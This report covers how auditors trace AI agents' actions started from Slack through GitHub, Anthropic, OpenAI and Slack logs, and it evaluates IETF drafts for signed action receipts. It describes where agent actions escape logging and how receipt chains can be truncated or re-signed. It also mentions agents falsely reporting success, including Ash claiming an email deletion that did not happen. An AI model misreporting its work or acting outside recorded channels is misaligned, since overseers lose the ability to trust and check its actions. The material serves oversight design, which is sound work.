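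An auditor can also reach the session from the commits, which normally name the requester as Copilot's co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced in March 2026 that every commit message would include an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer, a line with a permanent link to the session's log. That log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can open it by default, so the auditor doesn't need to own the enterprise account.

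Copilot has also signed its commits since April. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the resulting "Verified" mark is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The mark doesn't indicate whether Ana asked for the change or had the right to ask for it.

In July GitHub gave some enterprises access to the prompts, responses and tool calls themselves. To qualify, an enterprise must use managed accounts, which it controls on its employees' behalf. It can have GitHub stream the records to its own systems or request the last 48 hours of records on demand. Three weeks after the event, the auditor has these records only if somebody turned on streaming beforehand.

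Each streamed record includes a user ID, a time and the text of one request or response. GitHub shortens the text if the record would exceed 1 MB. The published list of fields does not include "agent_session_id", so unless that identifier appears in the text, the auditor has to match these records to the audit log by user and time.

### Do Copilot's records still name Ana?

GitHub does not attribute a pull request from a shared Slack conversation to a person, but the commits in it have their own authors. In November, GitHub still described the person who started the task as the co-author of Copilot's commits, with no exception for Slack. The August page on the audit log also has no exception for Slack in its description of the "user" field.

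Ana's name may therefore still be in the commits and the audit log, even though it is missing from the top of the pull request. One reason to doubt this is that GitHub requires an extra approval for these pull requests, which it would hardly need if it could identify Ana and exclude her own approval. The pages that describe the co-author and the "user" field don't mention shared conversations. A company can check by starting a harmless session in a channel and reading the commit message and the log entry.

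Chloe is not the co-author, even if Ana is. The auditor can find the time-zone idea only in the session log, the Slack thread or whatever part of the thread Copilot copied into the pull request.

### Claude Tag and the link to the thread

If the agent was Claude, the auditor can follow the link in the pull request to the Slack thread and read Ana's mention, which may be enough to show who asked. Anthropic says each commit also includes the link.

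Claude's work could be harder to find in GitHub's audit log than Copilot's. GitHub's page on agent events explains how to filter for Copilot but does not specify whether "actor_is_agent" also marks agents from other companies, so the auditor should search for the Claude app by name.

Anthropic gives administrators an Activity page with tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events. The page shows who created a routine, but it has no equivalent for an ordinary request like Ana's. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked."

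The network events are a downloadable list of requests that Claude made to other systems. In July, according to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, the list left out traffic to MCP servers and traffic from Git, the software that transfers code changes, so it would not have shown Claude pushing the date fix. By December Anthropic was calling the list "best effort" and warning that a request can go through without appearing in it. The list can therefore be used as evidence that Claude made a request, but not that it didn't make one.

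Anthropic also advises administrators to check the connected service's own log. That log shows the service account the company set up for Claude, which doesn't identify Ana or the channel. If ten channels share the account, all their requests appear under the same name.

Work done through a personal connector appears under the member's name, which creates the opposite problem. Someone who reads only Google Drive's log may conclude that Ana opened a file herself, when in fact Claude read it for her.

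### What a session transcript adds

Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can retrieve a transcript of the session through the Compliance API, an interface for auditors' software. Companies on the Team plan can't, so they depend on the thread. According to Anthropic, a transcript contains the messages Claude was shown and who sent them, what it found in Slack searches and connected tools, and everything it said and did. Chloe's suggestion should appear in the transcript under her name.

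Finding the right transcript takes some care. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes how the records work, and an auditor would need to:

1. List the sessions from the day in question, without filtering by user. The filter looks for the session's owner, and a mention in a channel starts a session that belongs to the agent. A search for Ana's sessions would leave this one out.
2. Look at "started_by_user" in the list. It identifies the person who started the session "when one is recorded", so it can be empty. In the response that contains the transcript it is always empty, and a program that reads only transcripts will never find a requester there.
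3. Retrieve the transcript and look for the pull request's number or address in the tool results. Anthropic lists no field for the pull request or the Slack thread.
4. Check "sent_by_user_id", which identifies the sender of each message if Anthropic can attribute it.

By default, the interface truncates each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes. That is about 200 lines of code at 50 characters a line, so the end of a longer file may be missing. The auditor can raise the limit to about 1 MiB.

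Transcripts leave out images and the model's reasoning. If Chloe illustrated the problem with a screenshot of an invoice, the auditor will not see it in the transcript. The transcript shows that Claude received Chloe's message, but the auditor has to infer that the message influenced the code. That inference is easy here because nobody else mentioned time zones. If five people had suggested similar changes, the transcript might not show which suggestion Claude followed.

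### OpenAI's log of agent runs

Suppose instead that the agent was a ChatGPT workspace agent that Dan built and connected to his own GitHub account. GitHub shows Dan as the author of the pull request, although he may have been away at the time. Only OpenAI's compliance logs can show the agent's part in it.

These logs are available to companies on the Enterprise plan and to schools and universities on the Edu plan. In its April security overview, OpenAI lists the events they cover for workspace agents:

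- changes to the agent itself, such as its creation
- the start, completion or failure of a run
- messages that the agent wrote
- requests to connected services and their completion
- how the agent obtained its sign-in for a connected service
- the use of skills, which are reusable procedures
- the creation, change or deletion of triggers, which start the agent automatically
- the reading, writing or deletion of memories

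The sign-in event should help the auditor determine that the agent used Dan's account. But the list contains no event for a person's message or an approval, so if Chloe approved a write action in Slack, the auditor may not find her name.

OpenAI also offers traces of every run, which may contain more, but its overview does not specify whether they name the person who made the request in Slack. Elastic, which makes software for collecting and searching logs, says the workspace agent log includes "the acting user or agent", so the log might name only the agent for a run that began in Slack. Elastic says Codex's separate log covers prompts, responses and tool calls.

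OpenAI delivers the events in files that each cover roughly ten minutes. It aims to include 99% of events within 30 minutes, and the rest may take longer, so an auditor who finds nothing twenty minutes after an incident should look again later. OpenAI also promises to deliver each event at least once, so some may arrive twice. Copies share an "event_id", and an auditor who counts lines without checking it might conclude that the agent opened two pull requests when it opened one.

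### Slackbot and everyone else's agents in Slack

Slack's audit log is available only on its Enterprise plans. Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* explains that each entry has an actor, an action, the item acted on and the place where it happened. The log covers only some events and does not include message content.

For its own assistant, Slack records the link between a person, an agent and a conversation. When Slackbot edits a canvas (a shared document) for someone, the entry includes these extra fields, adapted here from Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*:

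```
action: canvas_edited
acting_agent: Slackbot
agent_message:
  channel_id: D0123EXAMPLE
  message_ts: "1790848805.000200"
  thread_ts: "1790848800.000100"
```

"acting_agent" distinguishes Slackbot's edit from one the person made by hand. "agent_message" identifies a message by its channel, timestamp and thread timestamp, so the auditor can find the conversation directly. Slack also has an event for canvas updates that Slackbot applied without the usual approval preview.

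Slack documents these fields only for Slackbot. For agents in code channels, Slack's audit log covers the channel but not the agent's work. It records when a person or an agent creates or archives a code channel, and when people join or leave. The entry for a new code channel includes the agent's app and an identifier that marks the channel as an agent's. In Slack's sample entry for a channel that an app created, the actor is the app's own bot user, so the entry for Ana's code channel may not name her.

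Slack says that individual actions, such as posting a diff, are "not separately audited" but remain visible as channel content. The code channel's properties name the person who started the session and may also identify the message it came from. They include a session identifier that the agent's maker can match to a session in its own system. An auditor who checks only the audit log will miss these properties. An agent that answers in an ordinary thread doesn't leave them at all.

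### The answers side by side

The table assumes that Ana made her request in a channel and that the company has the plans needed for each log.

| | Copilot | Claude Tag | ChatGPT workspace agent | Slack's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Perhaps the commit's co-author and the log's "user"; unconfirmed for channels | The linked thread, and the transcript if it has a recorded starter | Unclear for runs in Slack | The code channel's properties |
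| Which agent? | Copilot, marked as an agent | The Claude GitHub App | The agent, in OpenAI's log only | The app in the code channel's creation entry |
| Whose credentials? | The app's | The service account's, or a member's for personal connectors | The builder's connection, probably shown by the sign-in event | No record |
| Which messages? | The session log and the thread | The transcript | The agent's own messages, perhaps more in the run's trace | The messages still in the channel |
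| Who approved? | Reviewers on GitHub | Reviewers on GitHub | Reviewers on GitHub; no approval event in OpenAI's list | No record for these agents |
| What changed? | The pull request | The pull request | The pull request | Any diff the agent posted |
| Date of the documents (all 2026) | Commits: March and April; streaming: July; audit log: August; sessions and Slack: November | Network export: July and December; stored data: August; transcripts: November | Events: April; Elastic: September | Audit log: August; code channels: December |

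### Why the thread is not a complete record

If an auditor can't get a transcript, the Slack thread is a poor substitute, because people can edit or delete messages after the agent has read them. Suppose Chloe realises her mistake and changes "use the customer's time zone" to "use the date at head office". Anyone who reads the thread later will think the agent ignored her. If she deletes the message, the agent will appear to have chosen the customer's time zone on its own.

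Claude Tag's transcripts avoid this problem because Anthropic keeps both the earlier and the edited text. A reply deleted in Slack also stays in any transcript that already includes it. GitHub's Slack documentation does not explain what happens to Copilot's copy of a message when someone edits the original.

An agent can be influenced by material that isn't in the thread. Claude can search Slack, read other channels it belongs to and retrieve data from connected tools. If it found the time-zone rule in an old planning document, the thread might contain only Ana's request and Claude's summary. Copilot's work can also continue outside Slack, because people can pick up the pull request on GitHub or in a terminal. If Dan asks for one more change there, his instruction will be in the session's log but not in the billing channel.

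The thread also contains messages that had no influence on the agent's work. Someone may have commented after the agent finished, and that comment looks like part of the request unless the auditor compares the times.

### Joining four logs by time

When two logs have no identifier in common, the tempting method is to match their timestamps. The auditor takes the time of the pull request and looks for the last request before it. Suppose the billing team was busy that morning:

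| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana asks Claude to fix the invoice dates |
| 10:12 | Farah, in another thread, asks Claude to change the invoice footer |
| 10:15 | Claude opens the pull request for the dates |
| 10:20 | Claude opens the pull request for the footer |

The last request before 10:15 is Farah's, so this method blames her for the date change. The method works only if nobody else makes a request while the agent is busy. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour and the job takes d hours, the chance of that is

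e^(−λd)

With six requests an hour and a 20-minute job, the auditor's chance of picking the right request is e^(−2), or about 14%. A wrong request might still come from the right person. Real requests tend to cluster around incidents, which is also when an auditor is most likely to need an answer.

The method also identifies the wrong person when Claude opened the pull request without being asked, either as part of a scheduled routine or after joining a conversation unprompted. There will still be an earlier message from someone, and the method will treat that person as the requester even though they had nothing to do with it.

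Timestamps can be misleading. Anthropic warns that consecutive messages in a Claude Tag transcript can share a timestamp or be slightly out of order, and tells auditors to keep the messages in the order the interface returns them. With OpenAI's logs, a program that dates events by when the file arrived, rather than when each event happened, could be off by half an hour.

An auditor can narrow a search by time, but should match records by identifier wherever one exists. For Copilot, the auditor can go from the commit's trailer to the session. For Claude Tag, the auditor can go from the pull request to the thread, then use the pull request's number to confirm that the transcript is the right one. For the workspace agent, OpenAI's log should show a completed request to GitHub, but OpenAI's overview doesn't specify whether the entry includes the pull request's number. If the entry doesn't include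 it, the auditor may have to rely on time, and should describe the requester's identity as probable.

### How long the evidence lasts

The accountants complained after three weeks. Had they waited until the end of the quarter, some of the logs would have been gone:

| Record | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|
| Copilot prompts and responses, on demand | 48 hours |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | 30 days |
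| Copilot's entries in GitHub's audit log | 180 days |
| Copilot's cloud sessions | Users can archive them but not delete them |
| Claude Tag transcripts | No fixed period by default |
| Anthropic's activity feed | Six years |
| Slack's audit log | Entries go back as far as March 2018 |

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* tells customers to download logs continuously if they want to keep them for more than 30 days. Anthropic keeps its activity feed for six years, whatever retention period the customer chooses. The feed records events in the customer's Claude account, such as someone starting a chat, but the text of Ana's session is in the transcript, which follows different rules.

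By December, owners on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could set Claude Tag sessions to be deleted automatically after 30 days or more without activity. Viewing a session in Slack does not count as activity. Claude sometimes starts a separate session for part of a task, and only activity within that session keeps it from being deleted. The session in which Claude wrote the date fix could therefore be deleted while people are still talking in the thread that led to it.

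Anthropic's audit log does not record these automatic deletions or any that begin in Slack. If someone deletes the billing channel in Slack, Anthropic also deletes the channel's transcripts. The link in the pull request then no longer leads to the thread, and the auditor can't reconstruct the thread from the transcript. Slack's audit log should still show that somebody deleted the channel, but that log never contained the messages.

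## Signed receipts for agent actions: what a record should contain and what it can prove

To trace the invoice change, the auditor had to trust logs that GitHub, Slack or the agent's maker controls. Whoever runs a log may be able to alter it undetected. An action receipt is a signed record of one agent action. An outsider can check whether the receipt was changed after signing, without help from the company that produced it.

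### Four drafts and their authors

Four Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose receipts for different points in an agent's work:

- *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign a statement of what the agent may do before it starts.
- *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) records whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool.
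- *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) records what an agent attempted and whether it succeeded.
- *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts such records to SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture in which an independent service registers signed statements in a log.

All four are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no formal standing as standards. Toraman gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the draft lists none. The draft on agent authorisation by Kasselman and colleagues has at least been adopted by a working group.

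Each author is also affiliated with a company: Nancy Sahu with kriya native, Tom Farley with ScopeBlind, Tora Toraman with NordenSoft and Ryan Nelson with Authproof. All four describe software that already implements their format, so they may have a commercial interest in its success.

### Building a chain of two receipts

Suppose Ana asks for the date fix. The agent pushes its changes to a branch at 10:00 and opens a pull request a minute later. In Sahu's format, the software that controls the agent's actions could produce these receipts:

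```
Receipt 1
{
  "step_id": "1",
  "action_id": "repo.push",
  "params": { "branch": "fix-dates", "repo": "invoicing" },
  "success": true,
  "ts_ms": 1791367200000,
  "actor": { "agent": "channel-agent", "user": "ana" },
  "public_key": K,
  "signature": S1
}

Receipt 2
{
  "step_id": "2",
  "action_id": "pull_request.create",
  "params": { "branch": "fix-dates", "repo": "invoicing" },
  "success": true,
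  "ts_ms": 1791367260000,
  "actor": { "agent": "channel-agent", "user": "ana" },
  "prev_hash": H1,
  "public_key": K,
  "signature": S2
}
```

K, S1, S2 and H1 stand for long strings of letters and digits. In the real log, each receipt takes up a single line. The software builds the chain as follows:

1. It puts the contents of receipt 1 into one fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no spaces between them. Otherwise two programs could write the same facts as different bytes, and a genuine signature would appear to be false.
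2. It signs that form with a private key, which produces S1. Anyone who has the matching public key, K, can check the signature but can't create one.
3. It calculates a hash of the finished line, including S1. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
4. It puts this hash, H1, into receipt 2 before signing it, so S2 also covers H1.

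In symbols:

H1 = SHA-256(receipt 1, including S1)

S2 = Sign(private key, contents of receipt 2, including H1)

An auditor checks both signatures, recalculates H1 and compares K with a public key obtained separately from the company. Without this comparison, a forger could sign an invented chain with a new key and include the matching public key.

Sahu doesn't claim to have invented signed or hash-chained receipts, and lists several similar drafts. Sahu's format differs in that each hash covers the previous line exactly as stored. If a log-collecting tool adds a space to receipt 1, that receipt's signature still passes, but the link in receipt 2 fails. Farley's format converts each receipt to a fixed form before hashing it, so the added space wouldn't break the link.

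### Changing one name

After the accountants complain, suppose someone changes "ana" to "ben" in receipt 1. The table shows which checks would still pass.

| What the person does | Signature on receipt 1 | Link in receipt 2 | Signature on receipt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the name | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Also replaces H1 with the new hash | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Also signs both receipts again with the company's private key | Passes | Passes | Passes |
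| Deletes receipt 2 instead of changing anything | Passes | No longer there | No longer there |

Sahu gives a similar test with real keys and hashes. In it, changing "alice" to "mallory" makes the signature fail on the first line and breaks the link on the second.

Someone without the key can't alter the name and get the chain to pass, but the company that holds the key can.

### Having Ana sign first

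Ana's name in receipt 1 comes from the agent's software, and Ana herself has signed nothing. Nelson treats the company that builds and runs the agent, the "operator", as a party that might misrepresent what the user allowed. For the date fix, the procedure would be:

1. The operator shows Ana the agent's standing instructions, the actions it wants to take, any prohibitions and a time limit.
2. Ana signs them with her own private key, ideally one stored in secure hardware.
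3. A log that only accepts additions records the receipt and returns a proof with the time.
4. The agent starts work, and its software checks each action against the receipt.

A mention in Slack isn't enough, since Ana has to review and sign the details. The receipt lists the permitted operations and resources, and the agent may do nothing else. Because the list can't contain natural language, somebody must turn "do what we agreed in the thread" into something like "write to invoicing". If the agent needs another permission, it can ask Ana to sign a small receipt for that action.

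The receipt also contains a hash of the operator's instructions. This would have helped with Billing Helper, the ChatGPT agent whose instructions Dan could edit while it used Ana's mailbox. His edit would change the hash, and the software would refuse to act under Ana's old receipt. But because the operator's software supplies the instructions for this check, a dishonest operator could submit the old text and give the model new text. Nelson's optional measurement of the model and its settings is meant to detect such substitutions.

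Another optional check covers changes to Ana's roles. If her manager lowers her access from Write to Read, by default the software permits the action and requests a new authorisation. A company that wants the agent to stop has to choose the "block" setting.

Chloe's time-zone suggestion could still get into the code, because following it only requires writing to the invoicing repository. Nelson lets the receipt list trusted sources of instructions, such as "user" or "verified_tool", and the software rejects actions from any source not on the list. But the software skips this check when an action has no source label, and it can't reliably label an edit that either Ana's or Chloe's message might have prompted.

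### What an overseer needs to know

The cases so far suggest eleven things that a record should contain:

- The requester, because a pull request may carry only the app's name.
- The agent and the session, so that the auditor can find the transcript and separate this job from others running at the same time.
- The credential the agent used, which would reveal a builder's connection or an account that several channels share.
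- The source of authority for using it, such as Ana's own access or the channel's bundle. The credential alone may not show this.
- The instructing messages, kept apart from context. Ana asked for the fix, but Chloe supplied the rule about time zones.
- The policy decision and the version of the policy, because the rules may have changed before the audit.
- The approver, and what entitled that person to approve the action.
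- The exact target and parameters, because permission to write to a repository covers both correcting a date and deleting a test.
- The outcome, as confirmed by the target system, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.
- The audience of the output, because the agent may be allowed to read code that some people in the channel aren't.
- The time, preferably from a clock that the operator doesn't control.

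The next table shows which of these items each of the four drafts provides for. "No" means the format has no dedicated field for the item.

| | Sahu | Farley | Toraman | Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Optional name | No | Only a category, such as "HUMAN" | The user's public key |
| Agent and session | Optional agent name | Optional session; agent in some types of receipt | Agent | The agent's signature on each log entry |
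| Credential used | No | No | No | No |
| Source of authority | No | Optional evidence of authorisation | Only the requester's category | The user's signed grant |
| Instructions apart from context | No | No | No | Hash of the standing instructions; optional list of trusted sources |
| Policy decision | Possible in "params" | Yes, with an optional hash of the policy | Yes, with an optional hash of the policy | Yes, with a reason for each refusal |
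| Approver | Possible in "params" | Only that the action needs approval | Optional name, which nobody verifies | The user who signed |
| Target and parameters | In "params" | Tool name; optional hash of the input | Operation; hash of the parameters | Action type and destination; hash of the content |
| Outcome confirmed by the target | No | No | No | No |
| Audience of the output | No | No | No | No |
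| Time | The signer's clock | The signer's clock | The signer's clock | An outside timestamp service |

None of the drafts has a field for the credential the agent presented to GitHub, so an auditor with only the receipts might not notice a confused deputy. The keys they do record belong to whoever signed the receipt or the grant. The drafts also have no field for the audience, so the receipts wouldn't show that the agent had quoted private code in front of Chloe.

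A company could add some of this information itself. Sahu's "params" field accepts any structured data, so receipt 2 could include:

```
"params": {
  "audience": "billing-channel members at 10:01",
  "authority": "ana: write access",
  "branch": "fix-dates",
  "context": ["hash of Chloe's message"],
  "credential": "github-app",
  "instructions": ["hash of Ana's message"],
  "repo": "invoicing",
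  "session": "7f3c-example"
}
```

The new fields should go inside "params". The format allows additional fields elsewhere in the receipt, but the signature doesn't cover them. The next receipt's hash does cover them, so changing one in receipt 1 would break the link in receipt 2. But receipt 2 is the last in the chain, so an unsigned session identifier there could be changed without detection.

This approach is a workaround. Another company's software wouldn't be able to interpret the new fields, and Toraman's format forbids unknown fields, so additional claims would need separate records.

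### What a valid signature leaves open

A receipt can be valid even when what it reports is false. Ash, an agent in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox. A signed receipt marked `"success": true` would have passed every check, because the signature would only have shown that nobody had changed the report since it was signed.

A receipt marked "allow" is also easy to misread. Farley warns that it records permission to use a tool, and that the agent may never have used the tool or may have tried and failed. Showing what happened requires a second receipt after the action. Toraman's "EXECUTED" has a similar limit, because it covers both actions the software sent and actions it only attempted.

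In a companion draft, Toraman proposes checking payments against a public ledger, so that the evidence doesn't come only from the party that paid. For Ana's request, the auditor could check that the pull request exists on GitHub and contains the expected changes.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the action was authorised. In Sahu's sample receipts, an agent working for Alice asks to publish a software package, and the policy requires approval. Alice approves it 12 seconds later. Both receipts are valid, but whether Alice may approve her own agent's request depends on the company's rules. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in payments, where an agent can sign correctly while acting outside its delegated purpose. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) focuses on an organisation's approval of an agent's actions and describes itself as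 a complement to Nelson's draft.

Farley specifies how to calculate a hash of the policy, so that an outsider with the published policy can confirm which rules the software applied. But if those rules let everyone in the billing channel change the code, a receipt for Chloe's request would correctly show "allow". The auditor would still have to decide whether the company should have written that policy.

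A receipt may also list evidence for the decision, such as a statement that someone has checked the requester's identity. Farley advises auditors not to treat such evidence as independent unless another party has signed it with a key that the receipt's signer doesn't control. Even then, the statement isn't tied to a particular decision, so the signer could attach the same identity check to hundreds of receipts. The auditor has to judge whether the check was recent and relevant enough for the decision under review.

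### Actions without receipts

Deleting a receipt from the middle of a chain breaks the link from the next receipt, but deleting the newest receipts leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. This may help an operator hide the most damaging action, which is often the latest.

The usual remedy is for the company to sign a statement giving the number of receipts in the chain and the hash of the last one. If the statement gives a total of 20 and the company hands over 18, the auditor knows that two are missing. Farley points out that the company must send the statement somewhere it can't later rewrite, or it could delete the statement too.

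One such destination is a SCITT transparency service, which registers the receipt in its log and returns signed proof. Toraman cautions that registration alone doesn't stop the service from showing different versions of the log to different people. Detecting that requires continued monitoring and comparison. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an independent custodian runs the log, and the rules include a check for gaps in the numbering.

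These measures can't reveal an action that never produced a receipt. Farley's format is designed for a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to MCP tools. If the agent can also run a command that contacts GitHub directly, the proxy won't record what that command does. A company can reduce this risk by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic does with Agent Proxy, and having the software that adds them to requests sign the receipts.

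The auditor can also compare the receipts with the target's own log. Let R be the actions in the receipts and G the agent's actions in GitHub's log. Then

- G \ R contains actions that have no receipt
- R \ G contains receipts for actions that GitHub never logged

Comparing the receipts with GitHub's log can reveal a missing receipt for a pull request, but not for an action that GitHub doesn't log. The two lists also need a common identifier, such as the pull request's number. Farley proposes a hash of the agent, the type of action, the permissions needed and the time, which different systems could calculate independently. They would have to use exactly the same time, because a difference of one millisecond gives an unrelated hash.

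Refused actions need receipts as well. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) requires them for blocks, errors and timeouts, on the grounds that a record of successes alone can't show that the controls ever worked. Nelson requires the software to log every refusal with its reason, because a sudden rise in refusals may mean that someone is planting instructions.

Busy teams will also have many chains. Sahu allows only one writer per chain, because two programs adding receipts at the same time could link both to the same previous receipt. If the channel agent and the testing agent keep separate chains, the auditor still has to work out how the actions in one relate to those in the other.

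### When the signer can't be trusted

An attacker who steals the private key can rewrite the chain as easily as the company can, or invent a new one. Farley recommends replacing keys regularly and publishing the dates each one is valid. But the signer chooses the time on a receipt, so a thief with an old key can put an old date on a forgery.

An outside timestamp limits what someone who steals the signing key can do. Suppose an independent service timestamps the hash of the latest receipt at noon, and someone steals the key at three. The auditor can trust that the receipts up to noon are unchanged, since a rewritten version would have a different hash. Any receipt not covered by a timestamp from before the theft is suspect. More frequent timestamps leave fewer receipts in doubt, but the agent's software must be able to reach the service.

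A second signature also makes forgery harder. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a record that the party making a call can sign along with the agent that carries it out. A forger then needs both keys. The second signature adds little if one company holds both keys, and two honest signers can still be wrong about what happened on GitHub.

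Nelson's design gives the operator less power because Ana holds the key that signs her own grant. But the agent signs the later log entries, so Ana's signature is evidence of what she allowed, not of what the agent did.

### Keeping conversations private

Sahu, Toraman and Farley want to keep conversations such as Ana's thread out of receipts, because companies may store receipts for years and send them to outsiders. Sahu advises recording hashes and identifiers instead of messages or files, and Toraman forbids raw prompts, tool arguments and secrets. Farley also forbids these, but allows a "preview" of associated data such as a tool's input, so a receipt could contain the first 256 characters of that input.

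A hash of Chloe's message lets the auditor confirm that a stored copy matches what the agent read, even if she later edits the message in Slack. But a deleted message can't be recovered from its hash, so if the company deletes its transcripts after 30 days and the accountants complain after 60, the hash shows only that there was a message.

A hash of a short or predictable value can also reveal that value. Suppose a receipt contains the hash of a whole-pound salary between £20,000 and £200,000. An outsider can hash all 180,001 possible salaries in a moment and find the match. Toraman allows a hash that depends on a secret key, which prevents this, but then an outside auditor can't check the value without the key.

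Farley's solution is to add a different random value, called a salt, to each field before hashing it. The software then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs it. To reveal one of eight fields, the company gives the auditor the field, its salt and three other hashes. The auditor can confirm that the field belongs to the receipt without seeing the other seven. If the company later deletes a message and its salt, the chain still passes its checks, and nobody can recover the message by guessing.

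For Ana's request, this suggests keeping the thread in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion dates, and putting only salted hashes in the receipts. An auditor who has permission can then open Chloe's message, while a customer who checks the receipts can't. The deletion dates should leave enough time for complaints to arrive.

Receipts can reveal who asked for what and when, even if they contain no messages. Farley therefore says that a session identifier should not let people link different sessions by default, although an auditor may need to link them when a problem spans several sessions.

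### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Sahu and Gomes Marques both cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason for better records. Sahu mentions its requirement for automatic recording. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) ties the fields of receipts to Articles 12 and 26. Asqav, the company behind that profile, says in its post *An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts* that the profile builds on Farley's format, makes several optional hashes compulsory and requires companies to keep receipts for high-risk AI systems for at least six months.

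Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. In the draft, Sahu describes this duty correctly and acknowledges that the Act prescribes no format, but also claims that "a format that only its author can check" can't meet the duty. Article 12 doesn't contain that condition or mention signatures or hash chains.

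It also requires much less detail than the list above. It lists specific contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log to name the requester or the audience. Articles 19 and 26 do support the six-month minimum, since they generally require companies to keep the logs they control for at least that long. For a high-risk use, a company would therefore probably have to export OpenAI's compliance logs, which are kept for only 30 days.

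The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as many of those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It would not normally cover an agent that corrects invoice dates, even if that agent shares a Slack channel with one that ranks applicants.

High-risk systems also have more time to comply, because an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Once the duties apply, an ordinary unsigned log could satisfy Article 12, although signed receipts might make it easier to convince a regulator that nobody had altered the records.
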